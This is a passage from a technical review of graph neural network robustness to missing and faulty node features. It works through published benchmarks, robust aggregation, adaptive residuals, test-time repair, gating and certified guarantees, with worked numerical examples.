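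Ferrini and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to sparse features, since a deleted entry was usually zero anyway. Their theorem covers features that are zeros and ones, with entries missing at a uniform rate $\mu$. For $n$ nodes with $F$ features each, deletion can reduce the information that the features provide about the classes by at most

$$nF\,\mu\,h_2(s) \text{ bits}, \qquad h_2(s) = -s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s),$$

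where $s$ is the expected share of zeros. The factor $h_2(s)$ is small when nearly all entries are zero.

The theorem is correct, but Ferrini and colleagues call its bound on information loss "loose in general", and on Cora the bound is too high to explain anything. Cora's features are 98.73% zeros, so the entropy per entry, $h_2(s)$, is 0.098 bits. With 2,708 × 1,433 = 3,880,564 entries, the bound is about 381,000 bits times $\mu$, the fraction of entries missing. The class labels contain at most 2,708 × log₂ 7, or about 7,600 bits. Once 2% of the entries are missing, the theorem allows the loss of all the information the features carry about the labels. On CiteSeer this happens at 1%. The theorem doesn't cover PubMed, because its features are word frequencies rather than zeros and ones.

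The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they suggest that redundancy matters more than sparsity. By the same calculation, the words in a Cora paper can carry up to 141 bits, while identifying its class takes at most 2.8. Many different words indicate the same subject, so losing some of them removes little information about the class.

One of the study's own tests supports this explanation. The researchers used a neural network to re-encode each air-quality station's seven measurements as 256 numbers. Such encodings usually contain few zeros. Yet deleting 70% of the new numbers lowered F1 only from 0.92 to 0.90, while deleting 20% of the original measurements lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86.

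### Four datasets with few zeros

For a harder test, Ferrini and colleagues assembled four datasets with few features, most of them nonzero:

- Synthetic has 1,000 nodes with five Gaussian features each, and a fixed two-layer GCN generates the classes.
- Air has 430 air-quality stations with seven measurements each. The task is to predict whether fine-particle pollution is low, medium or high.
- Electric has 2,000 connection points in a model of the Texas power grid, with five features each. The task is to predict the voltage level.
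- Tadpole has 555 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, with 15 clinical measurements each. The task is to predict the diagnosis.

The table gives the F1 score of a standard graph neural network that replaces missing features with zeros, when randomly chosen nodes send no features in both the training and test data.

| Silent nodes | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Synthetic | Air | Electric | Tadpole |
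|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

When half of the nodes send no features, the loss is 0.02 on Cora and 0.23 on Synthetic and Electric. Tadpole degrades less than the other three, possibly because its graph connects patients with similar values on the most informative measurements. The edges may therefore still carry some of the deleted information.

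Ferrini and colleagues compared methods using the area under the curve of F1 against the missing rate, which is roughly the average F1 over all rates. The next table averages this area over the five patterns.

| Method | Synthetic | Air | Electric | Tadpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Median filling | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mean filling | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
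| Feature propagation | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| PCFI | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GCNmf | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| FairAC | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GSPN (models the feature distribution) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GOODIE (also spreads known labels) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GNNmim | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GNNmim is the most consistent method, though not the best on every dataset. On Electric it trails GCNmf and FairAC, and on Tadpole it does no better than zero filling without a mask. Feature propagation did very well on word data but has no clear advantage here over the simplest filling methods.

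The averages also combine robustness with how well a method performs when no features are missing. On Air, FairAC scores only 0.73 with nothing missing, compared with 0.93 for GNNmim, but it still scores 0.69 when 90% of the nodes have no features. Its low average on Air mostly reflects its low starting score.

Adding a mask that marks missing features helps simple methods of filling them in more reliably than it helps the specialised methods. On the Synthetic dataset, adding the mask to GCNmf lowered its F1 by 0.145 even when no features were missing and the mask was all zeros, so the extra inputs themselves must have disrupted the method.

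Much of GNNmim's success comes from messages from neighbours. On Electric, with half the values missing in a class-dependent pattern, it scored 0.85. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that ignores the graph, scored 0.63. A standard graph neural network scored 0.56 after a statistical procedure called MICE filled the gaps.

The researchers also tested masks on large business, medical and sports databases with naturally occurring gaps. Compared with mean filling, the mask reduced average prediction error by 1% to 12% on three tasks and slightly improved results on a fourth. It made no real difference on a fifth, where only 0.07% of values were missing.

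### When the pattern changes after training

A model can also do worse when the pattern of missing values changes between training and use. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data with half of the values missing, mostly high ones, and then tested them with a quarter missing at random. They report that in most cases the models did worse than when both training and test data had half of the values missing in the original pattern. But in their tables, across four datasets and the five methods they highlight, the score was lower in only nine of the 20 cases, higher in seven and about the same in four. Even so, the models surprisingly often failed to benefit from having half as many missing values at test time.

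The clearest example is PCFI on Electric, which scored 0.82 when the pattern of missing features stayed the same but only 0.69 when the test data were complete. GNNmim performed well under this change, scoring 0.92 on the complete data.

GNNmim handled the opposite change well on the other three datasets, but not on Electric. After training with half of the values missing at random, it scored only 0.63 on complete data from Electric, while GCNmf scored 0.91. It scored 0.72 when a quarter of the test values were missing, mostly high ones. A likely reason is that the model was trained on masks that were about half ones, and never on a neighbourhood with no gaps. Replacing unreliable sensors with good ones would create this situation, so it makes sense to include some complete data in the training.

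### A few silent nodes, or a silent hub

The experiments with silent nodes do not show how much a few of them harm their neighbours, because Ferrini and colleagues silenced at least 10% of the nodes at a time and scored healthy and silent nodes together. On the Synthetic dataset, F1 with zero filling fell by 0.07 when 10% of the nodes were silent. If the model could only guess the classes of silent nodes at random, those nodes would account for roughly 0.05 of the drop and healthy nodes for the other 0.02. But the model can also use a silent node's neighbours, so it probably does better than chance, and the healthy nodes' share of the drop may be larger.

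Two tests described earlier come closer to the case of a few silent nodes, and both showed only small effects. Finkelshtein and colleagues set one nearby paper's features to zero, and the *OmniST* researchers removed whole air-quality stations. Removing a station is similar to masking it, so the second test provides little evidence about unmasked zeros.

Ferrini and colleagues chose their silent nodes without regard to position, so the effect of a silent hub has to be calculated. In the thermometer graph, a zero at the hub is an error of −20 degrees, and it spreads like any other wrong value. The table shows the result after one layer at node *a*, which reads 18°C and has only the hub as a neighbour.

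| Treatment of the silent hub | Node *a* after one layer |
|---|---|
| Zero, plain average | 9.0 |
| Zero, attention with sender coefficient +0.1 | 15.4 |
| Zero, attention with sender coefficient −0.1 | 2.6 |
| Masked, weights rescaled | 18.0 |
| Filled by feature propagation, plain average | 19.1 |

Masking keeps the false zero from reaching *a* but leaves it with only its own reading. Feature propagation does better here because it fills the hub's gap with 20.25, the average of four working thermometers. A node with missing features at the edge of the graph has only one neighbour, so its filled value is less reliable, but fewer nodes depend on it.

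## What limits the damage better than plain attention?

Masks work only for missing features. When features are wrong, a model must either detect the errors or limit how far one message can move the result. Averaging before attention, as in L-CAT and the hybrid networks, helps when every node is noisy but does not remove a single large error. The penalties in Robust GAT are constant as printed in the paper, so they offer no protection either.

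### Medians and medoids

The five messages in the earlier example, four of 1 and a faulty one of −9, have a mean of −1 but a median of 1. The median would still be 1 if the faulty message were −9,000. It fails once most of the messages are faulty. With three messages of −9 and two of 1, for example, the median is −9. A result's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move it arbitrarily far. A single bad input can do this to a mean, while a median withstands any share below half.

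Messages are usually vectors, which have no obvious middle value. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, start from the medoid, which is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others. Their soft medoid turns this choice into a smooth weighting, so that gradient descent can train through it:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{k}\|z_k - z_j\|\big)}{\sum_{q}\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{k}\|z_k - z_q\|\big)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j z_j .$$

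Here $z_j$ is the message from node $j$, and $T$ is a temperature. The output approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches zero, and the mean as $T$ becomes very large. In the example, the total distance to the other messages is 10 for each healthy message and 40 for the faulty one. At $T = 10$, the faulty message gets a weight of 0.012 and the output is 0.88. At $T = 100$, its weight is 0.16 and the output is −0.56.

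The soft medoid works like attention with a fixed score, but it compares each message with all the others, not just with the receiver's, so it can correct a faulty receiver. If the −9 is the node's own message, the output at $T = 10$ is still 0.88, while the distance score from the earlier example leaves that node at −7.3.

Geisler and colleagues prove that the soft medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at any finite temperature. Suppose $m$ of $n$ messages are faulty and sit together at distance $r$ from the healthy ones, which all coincide. A faulty message then has a total distance of $(n-m)r$ and a healthy one has $mr$, so the ratio of a faulty message's weight to a healthy one's is $\exp(-(n-2m)r/T)$. If most messages are healthy, this ratio shrinks faster than the error $r$ grows. The theorem guarantees only that the damage is finite. At $T = 100$, the most harmful error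 in the example is about 36, and it shifts the output by 2.8, enough to change the class.

In a sparse graph, healthy messages often don't make up a majority of those a node combines. Thermometer *a* has only its own reading and the hub's. With just two readings, neither is farther from the rest, so the soft medoid weights them equally and *a* ends at 44°C, as with a plain average.

The version for graph neural networks also multiplies by the layer's fixed weights, so the guarantee holds only if faulty messages have less than half of the total weight. A single faulty neighbour can exceed that share. For example, if a receiver of degree 5 has three healthy neighbours of degree 200 and a faulty one of degree 2, Kipf and Welling's weights give the faulty message 0.32 and the other four messages, including the receiver's own, a total of 0.29. The method is also slow at hubs because it computes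 the distance between every pair of messages.

Geisler and colleagues designed the soft medoid to defend against false edges. It made a GCN about 3 times as robust to altered edges on Cora ML, a version of Cora, and 5.5 times as robust on CiteSeer. Finkelshtein and colleagues later tested it against false features in their single-node study, where it did much worse than a plain GCN.

| Accuracy on the targets (%) | Cora, GCN | Cora, soft medoid | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, soft medoid | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, soft medoid |
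|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| One random node within reach altered | 71.5 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 22.1 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| One random node altered, no direct neighbours | 76.5 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 29.3 | 75.5 | 65.9 |

The breakdown theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns errors of unlimited size. The search could change only about 14 words per paper on Cora, so the altered message may not have been an outlier. A median can also be more sensitive than a mean to a small change in the middle value. If five messages are −1, −1, −0.1, 1 and 1, moving the middle one to 0.1 shifts the median by 0.2 but the mean by only 0.04.

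That could also explain why distance gave so little protection. Two layers of plain averaging over five messages each reduce an error from two hops away to roughly a twenty-fifth of its size, but two layers that each select the altered message pass the error on in full. On Cora, the soft medoid lost 30.0 points when the altered node could be a direct neighbour and 26.4 when it could not, compared with 9.0 and 4.0 for the GCN. This explanation is a guess, but the results show that a defence against false edges doesn't necessarily work against false features.

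### Letting each node choose between itself and its neighbours

*Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) presents AirGNN, a model designed for faulty features. The design starts from residual connections, which mix a node's original input back in at every layer. These let a network use many layers without making all nodes alike, but they also keep reintroducing a faulty node's error.

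One experiment gave 10% of the nodes random features and varied the number of layers up to 16. Without residual connections, extra layers greatly improved accuracy on the faulty nodes, up to a point, but soon reduced it on the healthy ones. With residual connections, accuracy on the healthy nodes generally kept rising, while the faulty nodes gained little. One fixed setting for all nodes therefore has to favour one group over the other.

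AirGNN sets the strength of the residual connection separately for each node. An ordinary neural network first transforms each node's feature into $x_i^{0}$ without using the graph. Then the model repeats three steps, ten times in their experiments:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} c_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \beta_i = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|y_i - x_i^{0}\|},\, 0\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow (1-\beta_i)\,x_i^{0} + \beta_i\, y_i .$$

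If a node's input lies within $\tau$ of its neighbourhood average $y_i$, then $\beta_i$ is zero and the node keeps its input. Otherwise it moves towards the average until it is $\tau$ away. The formula comes from penalising the distance between input and output, because squaring that distance would penalise large corrections too heavily.

The rule measures only how much a node differs from its neighbourhood, so a healthy node whose one neighbour is faulty looks faulty too. In the thermometer graph, with plain averaging, $\tau = 2$ and the hub stuck at 70°C, the first round moves the hub to 32.2 but also moves *a* from 18 to 42. Their values of $\beta$ are almost equal, at 0.95 for the hub and 0.92 for *a*. Later rounds repair some of the damage, since each one pulls every healthy node back towards its own reading.

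| After ten rounds | *h* | *a* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.0 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| AirGNN, $\tau = 2$ | 31.7 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 22.1 |

In their main test, Liu and colleagues trained on clean data and then gave random Gaussian features to between 1% and 30% of the nodes in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The low end of that range is about the closest the literature comes to testing a few isolated faults. They scored faulty and healthy nodes separately and reported the results only as curves. AirGNN beat GCN, GAT and two deeper models with residual connections on the faulty nodes at every percentage tested, and it also improved accuracy on the healthy nodes.

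With 10% of nodes faulty, Liu and colleagues report that the faulty nodes gave their own input an average weight of 0.2% on Cora, 1.2% on CiteSeer and 0.4% on PubMed, compared with 7.6%, 19.3% and 13.1% for healthy nodes. AirGNN therefore relies less on the input of faulty nodes on average, though even healthy nodes take most of their value from their neighbours. Liu and colleagues call $\beta$ a good indicator of faulty nodes, but averages don't show how many healthy nodes it would wrongly flag.

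The method relies on homophily, because it treats disagreement with neighbours as a sign of error. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method works on graphs where neighbours tend to differ, and that they did not test false features and false edges together.

### Repairing the data after training

Another approach keeps the trained model's weights fixed and changes its input. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes GTrans, which adds a correction to every node's features and can delete some edges. It finds both changes by gradient descent.

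Since the true classes of the test nodes are unknown, GTrans needs another measure of whether a correction helps. It compares each node's representation $z_i$, taken from the model's second-last layer, with two alternatives. One, $\hat z_i$, comes from the same graph with some edges dropped at random, and the other, $\tilde z_i$, from a graph with shuffled features. GTrans minimises

$$\sum_i \big(1 - \cos(\hat z_i, z_i)\big) - \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(\tilde z_i, z_i)\big),$$

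so it looks for features that make a node's representation insensitive to lost edges but clearly different from the representation under shuffled features. In the tests on faulty features, Jin and colleagues added the classification loss on the labelled training nodes.

A small enough gradient step on this substitute loss provably lowers the true loss too if the gradients of the two losses are positively correlated. An operator can't check this condition on the test nodes without knowing their classes. GTrans also doesn't force the corrected feature to be close to the true one, so it may help a classifier without recovering what a broken sensor should have read.

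The test follows Liu and colleagues but uses more faulty nodes. In it, 10% to 40% of the test nodes have random Gaussian features. The table gives accuracy over all test nodes on Cora when 30% of them are faulty.

| Model | Before repair (%) | After repair with the same model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 44.3 | 67.4 |
| APPNP (fixed residual connections) | 48.3 | 70.4 |
| AirGNN | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GAT | 21.2 | 54.6 |

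The repair helped every model, including AirGNN. The text gives the GCN's overall gain as 31.0 points, but the table shows 23.1. A graph repaired with one model can also work for another. GAT reached 64.9% on the graph repaired with AirGNN, which was better than its result on the graph repaired with GAT itself.

Healthy nodes make up 70% of the test set, so even if GAT misclassified every faulty node before repair, it got at most 30% of the healthy ones right. The same calculation gives at most 63% for the GCN. The faulty nodes evidently did great damage to healthy ones through attention, even though they made up only about 11% of the network if the test set was Cora's usual 1,000 papers.

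However, these faults are far larger than any real error in word data. A vector of 1,433 standard Gaussian numbers has a length of about 38, while the vector for a paper with 19 listed words has a length of about 4.4. A faulty node needs errors of that size to capture attention in GAT, although Jin and colleagues did not record the attention weights.

### When the wrong features look ordinary

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic errors in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. In networks whose nodes carry text, such as papers or product descriptions, they replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with different text written by a language model. The test nodes made up a fifth of each network, so about 8% of all nodes were faulty. The replacement text is wrong for its node, but its feature vector looks like any other.

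The table compares this with a search for harmful edge changes, with features based on word counts. WikiCS is a network of linked Wikipedia articles.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, text replaced | 82.7 | 60.7 | 82.0 | 78.5 |
| GAT, text replaced | 82.9 | 61.8 | 83.1 | 71.5 |
| APPNP, text replaced | 80.1 | 38.4 | 67.8 | 50.2 |
| GCN, edges altered | 66.1 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 20.4 |
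| GAT, edges altered | 67.5 | 57.3 | 80.2 | 39.5 |
| APPNP, edges altered | 69.1 | 64.4 | 83.8 | 57.4 |

Here GAT was about as accurate as the GCN, and its average rank across eight networks was slightly better. The contrast with the 21.2% on Cora suggests that the size of the error affects attention more than the mere presence of faulty nodes does. But the two studies also used different amounts of training data (Lei and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes), so the comparison is only suggestive.

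APPNP did worst of the three on replaced text and best on altered edges. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that fixed residual connections preserve a faulty node's error. The same connections help against false edges, because the node's own feature is still correct in that case.

Lei and colleagues found this trade-off across many models. Their main comparison used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each text into a feature vector. GNNGuard, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, was among the best models against altered edges, reaching 83.0% on WikiCS compared with 31.5% for a GCN. But GNNGuard and RUNG, another model designed to resist false edges, were vulnerable to replaced text, while the plain GCN and GAT held up well. This is probably because a similarity filter cuts a faulty node off from the neighbours that could have corrected it. The scores include the faulty nodes,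 so any errors this causes on them lower the scores.

Their own remedy, SFT-auto, trains a language model both to classify nodes and to detect replaced text. When it flags a node, it predicts that node's class from its neighbours alone and removes the flagged text from the input for other nodes. The faulty node can then still use information from healthy nodes without passing its bad text to them, which a similarity filter does not allow. SFT-auto was the most balanced model across the two kinds of attack.

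The approach depends on recognising the fault. When Lei and colleagues replaced the language model with a GCN, detection became 6 to 17 times worse. SFT-auto was also trained on examples of replaced text, so the test does not show how well it would detect a kind of error that was not in its training data.

### Temperature and gating

Two smaller changes keep the attention layer and add controls to it. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Graph Attention Networks with Learnable Temperature*, the latest version of their work on the subject, pair the learned temperature described earlier, $T$, with a learned gate that multiplies the features:

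$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/T)}, \qquad g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i + b_g).$$

The gate has a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the transformed feature, and that number controls how much of the entry gets through. The gate can act on each message before the attention step or on the combined result afterwards.

Their theorem on temperature covers noise on every node. In the two-class block model with the distance score, they measure how well the attention-weighted sum of the neighbours' *true* classes separates the two classes. When the noise is very strong, the scores carry no information about class, and the variance of this sum is proportional to $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$, which is smallest when all weights are equal. With four neighbours, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.52, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. A high temperature makes the weights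 more equal, so it separates the classes better than the standard $T = 1$ under such noise.

In other words, the best attention under extreme noise is close to a plain average. The theorem leaves out the noise in the messages. It also shows only that a better temperature exists, and doesn't show that training finds it.

A higher temperature can weaken attention's protection against a single faulty node. In the five-message example with a score gap of 3, the output is 0.88 at $T = 1$, 0.16 at $T = 3$, and negative at $T = 4$. The layer has only one temperature, so a higher value that suits noisy nodes elsewhere in the graph also weakens the protection against this faulty node.

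The theorem on gating assumes that each feature entry has a probability $\rho$ of being replaced by a random number with standard deviation $\eta$, and that an ideal gate sets exactly the replaced entries to zero. The gate doesn't change the average score gap between same-class and other-class neighbours, but it stops the variance of the scores from growing with $\eta^2$. For a single entry with class means of ±1, a score coefficient of 1, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 10$, the gap is 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is at least 4.3 without the gate and at most 2 with it. The theorem gives the best case, because a learned gate has only the values to identify bad entries by.

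A gate on each message depends on the sender's feature, so it could shrink a faulty neighbour's message if it has learned to detect faults during training. A gate on the combined result depends only on the receiver's feature, so it cannot shrink one neighbour's message separately from the rest.

Ma and colleagues checked the two mechanisms by adding noise to Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. The learned temperature generally rose with Gaussian noise, most clearly on Cora and CiteSeer and in the deeper layers on ogbn-arxiv. The average gate value tended to fall as more entries were replaced, particularly in early layers. Both changes went in the expected direction, but the plots show only the learned settings, not accuracy under noise.

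On clean data, temperature and gating have mixed effects on GAT's accuracy. Together they raised it from 80.8% to 81.5% on Cora. Gating alone raised it from 71.1% to 76.2% on Pokec, a social network, but lowered it from 17.3% to 14.4% on a network of chemistry papers. Temperature alone lowered it from 78.9% to 77.9% on a large network of Amazon products.

### What a proof can guarantee

Tests cover only the faults that someone tried. A certificate covers every fault within stated limits, and those limits are tight.

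Zügner and Günnemann published one of the first certificates for false features in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). It assumes a trained GCN, intact edges, binary features, and a cap on the number of changed entries per node and in total. If the network only averaged its inputs, the limit would follow from the alarm thresholds worked out earlier. Thermometer *a* is 15.4 degrees short of an alarm and takes 35% of its input from the hub, so no hub error below 44 degrees can set it off. A real network also contains ReLU, and an exact answer then takes a lot of computation, so the certificate replaces ReLU with a wider range of outputs that includes all the ones ReLU could produce. If nothing in this wider range can change the prediction, the real network is safe. If something can, the real network may still be safe, but the certificate cannot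 confirm it.

The guarantees are small compared with the loss of a whole node. When Schuchardt and colleagues treated each prediction separately on CiteSeer, they could certify an average of seven word deletions, fewer than it would take to blank out one typical paper.

Zügner and Günnemann also used the certificate during training, to reward a model for predictions that can be proven safe. In the single-node study, the accuracy of a GCN trained this way fell by 5.3 points on Cora, from 79.7% to 74.4%, compared with 9.0 points for an ordinary GCN. It fell by only 0.3 points when the altered node was not a direct neighbour. But on CiteSeer, the GCN trained this way was less accurate than the ordinary one both on clean data, where it reached 58.0%, and under attack, where it reached 44.5% against 47.7%.

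Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that robust models are as vulnerable as a standard GCN, which is too pessimistic for this model on Cora. They also tried adversarial training, where half of the loss comes from graphs with an altered node, but it did not help. They attribute this partly to the small number of labelled nodes.

Scholten and colleagues dropped the cap on the size of the change, so their certificate covers a node that sends anything at all. Their method runs the model on many random copies of the graph, each with some edges deleted and some nodes' features hidden, and takes a majority vote. A faulty node can change a vote only in the copies where its message gets through. If that happens with probability $\Delta$ and the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes, the result is safe when

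$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose each copy drops half of the edges and hides half of the nodes' features, and no faulty node has a second route to the receiver.

| Faulty nodes | Chance that a faulty message gets through | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One, two hops away | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| One direct neighbour | 0.25 | 75% |
| Two direct neighbours | 0.44 | 94% |
| Three direct neighbours | 0.58 | No guarantee possible |
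| The receiver itself | 0.5 | No guarantee possible |

Deleting more edges lowers $\Delta$, but it also removes the healthy messages that make a graph neural network useful. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original model, and the vote share is estimated from a finite sample of copies.

A third kind of guarantee concerns average damage instead of the worst case. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues develop it in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (2024). The influence matrix shows the main idea. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so for a GCN with plain averaging, an error $\delta_i$ at node $i$ changes all outputs together by at most

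$$\|W_L\| \cdots \|W_1\|\; I_i\; \|\delta_i\|,$$

where $I_i$ is the node's total influence and $\|W\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Unlike the estimate based on active routes, this upper limit needs no assumption about ReLU. Averaging it over possible errors limits the expected damage, and dividing by a threshold limits the chance of exceeding that threshold.

The bound can be very loose. If one thermometer, chosen at random, is wrong by 50 degrees, the expected total shift over all six outputs is 50 degrees. The bound puts the chance of a total shift above 80 degrees at no more than 62.5%, but the true chance is 17%, because only an error at the hub can cause a shift that large. The formula also assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover attention. Using it to limit flipped predictions would also require knowing the margins.

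The limit is lower when the trained matrices don't stretch their inputs, so one possible defence is to prevent that stretching. If each of two matrices can stretch a vector threefold, the limit is nine times as high as with matrices that preserve length. GCORN, the model from the same paper, keeps its matrices close to length-preserving. In the replaced-text test by Lei and colleagues with word-count features, GCORN reached 77.3% on Cora and 54.5% on CiteSeer, behind the plain GCN's 82.7% and 60.7%. GCORN was also less accurate than the GCN on clean data in a related test, so its lower scores probably reflect lower accuracy to begin with more than greater sensitivity to replaced text.

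### A test for a particular network

Published rankings change with the type of fault, its size and the graph, so an operator should test the actual model and data.

1. Train the model as usual, fix its weights and record its predictions on clean data. Train a second model on the same features without the graph.
2. Choose where to place the faults. Start with single random nodes, then take the hubs, then the neighbours of important nodes that have few other neighbours. Repeat with several faulty nodes at once, both scattered and in a cluster.
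3. Choose the faults. Include missing features with whatever filler the software really uses, another node's features copied over, and readings stuck at each end of the instrument's range. Testing both ends matters because a GAT may ignore one and copy the other. A published worst-case search can then show the model's exposure, in a separate column from the random faults.
4. For each fault, count the predictions that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right, by distance from the faulty node. Score the faulty node itself separately.
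5. Report the spread of the damage as well as the average, and list the worst faults.

The distance between a flipped prediction and the faulty node also helps check the test. A two-layer model with fixed weights passes information only two hops, so a flip three hops away means that something else connects the nodes, such as normalisation over the whole graph or a global attention layer. In attention models, recording the weight each neighbour gives the faulty node would show whether a flip comes from capture.

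Detecting rare but severe faults takes many trials. If none of 100 random faults flips more than ten predictions, the true share of faults that do could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The baseline is a model that doesn't use the graph. A fault can change its prediction only at the faulty node, but the model gets no benefit from neighbours' information. Suppose the graph model is 5 percentage points more accurate on a clean network of 1,000 nodes, which means 50 fewer errors. If each fault causes an average of two extra errors at healthy nodes, the graph model loses its advantage at those nodes after about 25 simultaneous faults, or sooner if the faults are at hubs. Faulty nodes need a separate comparison because the graph may be their only source of correct information. When Liu and colleagues altered the features of the nodes they were scoring, the model without the graph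 was the most vulnerable.
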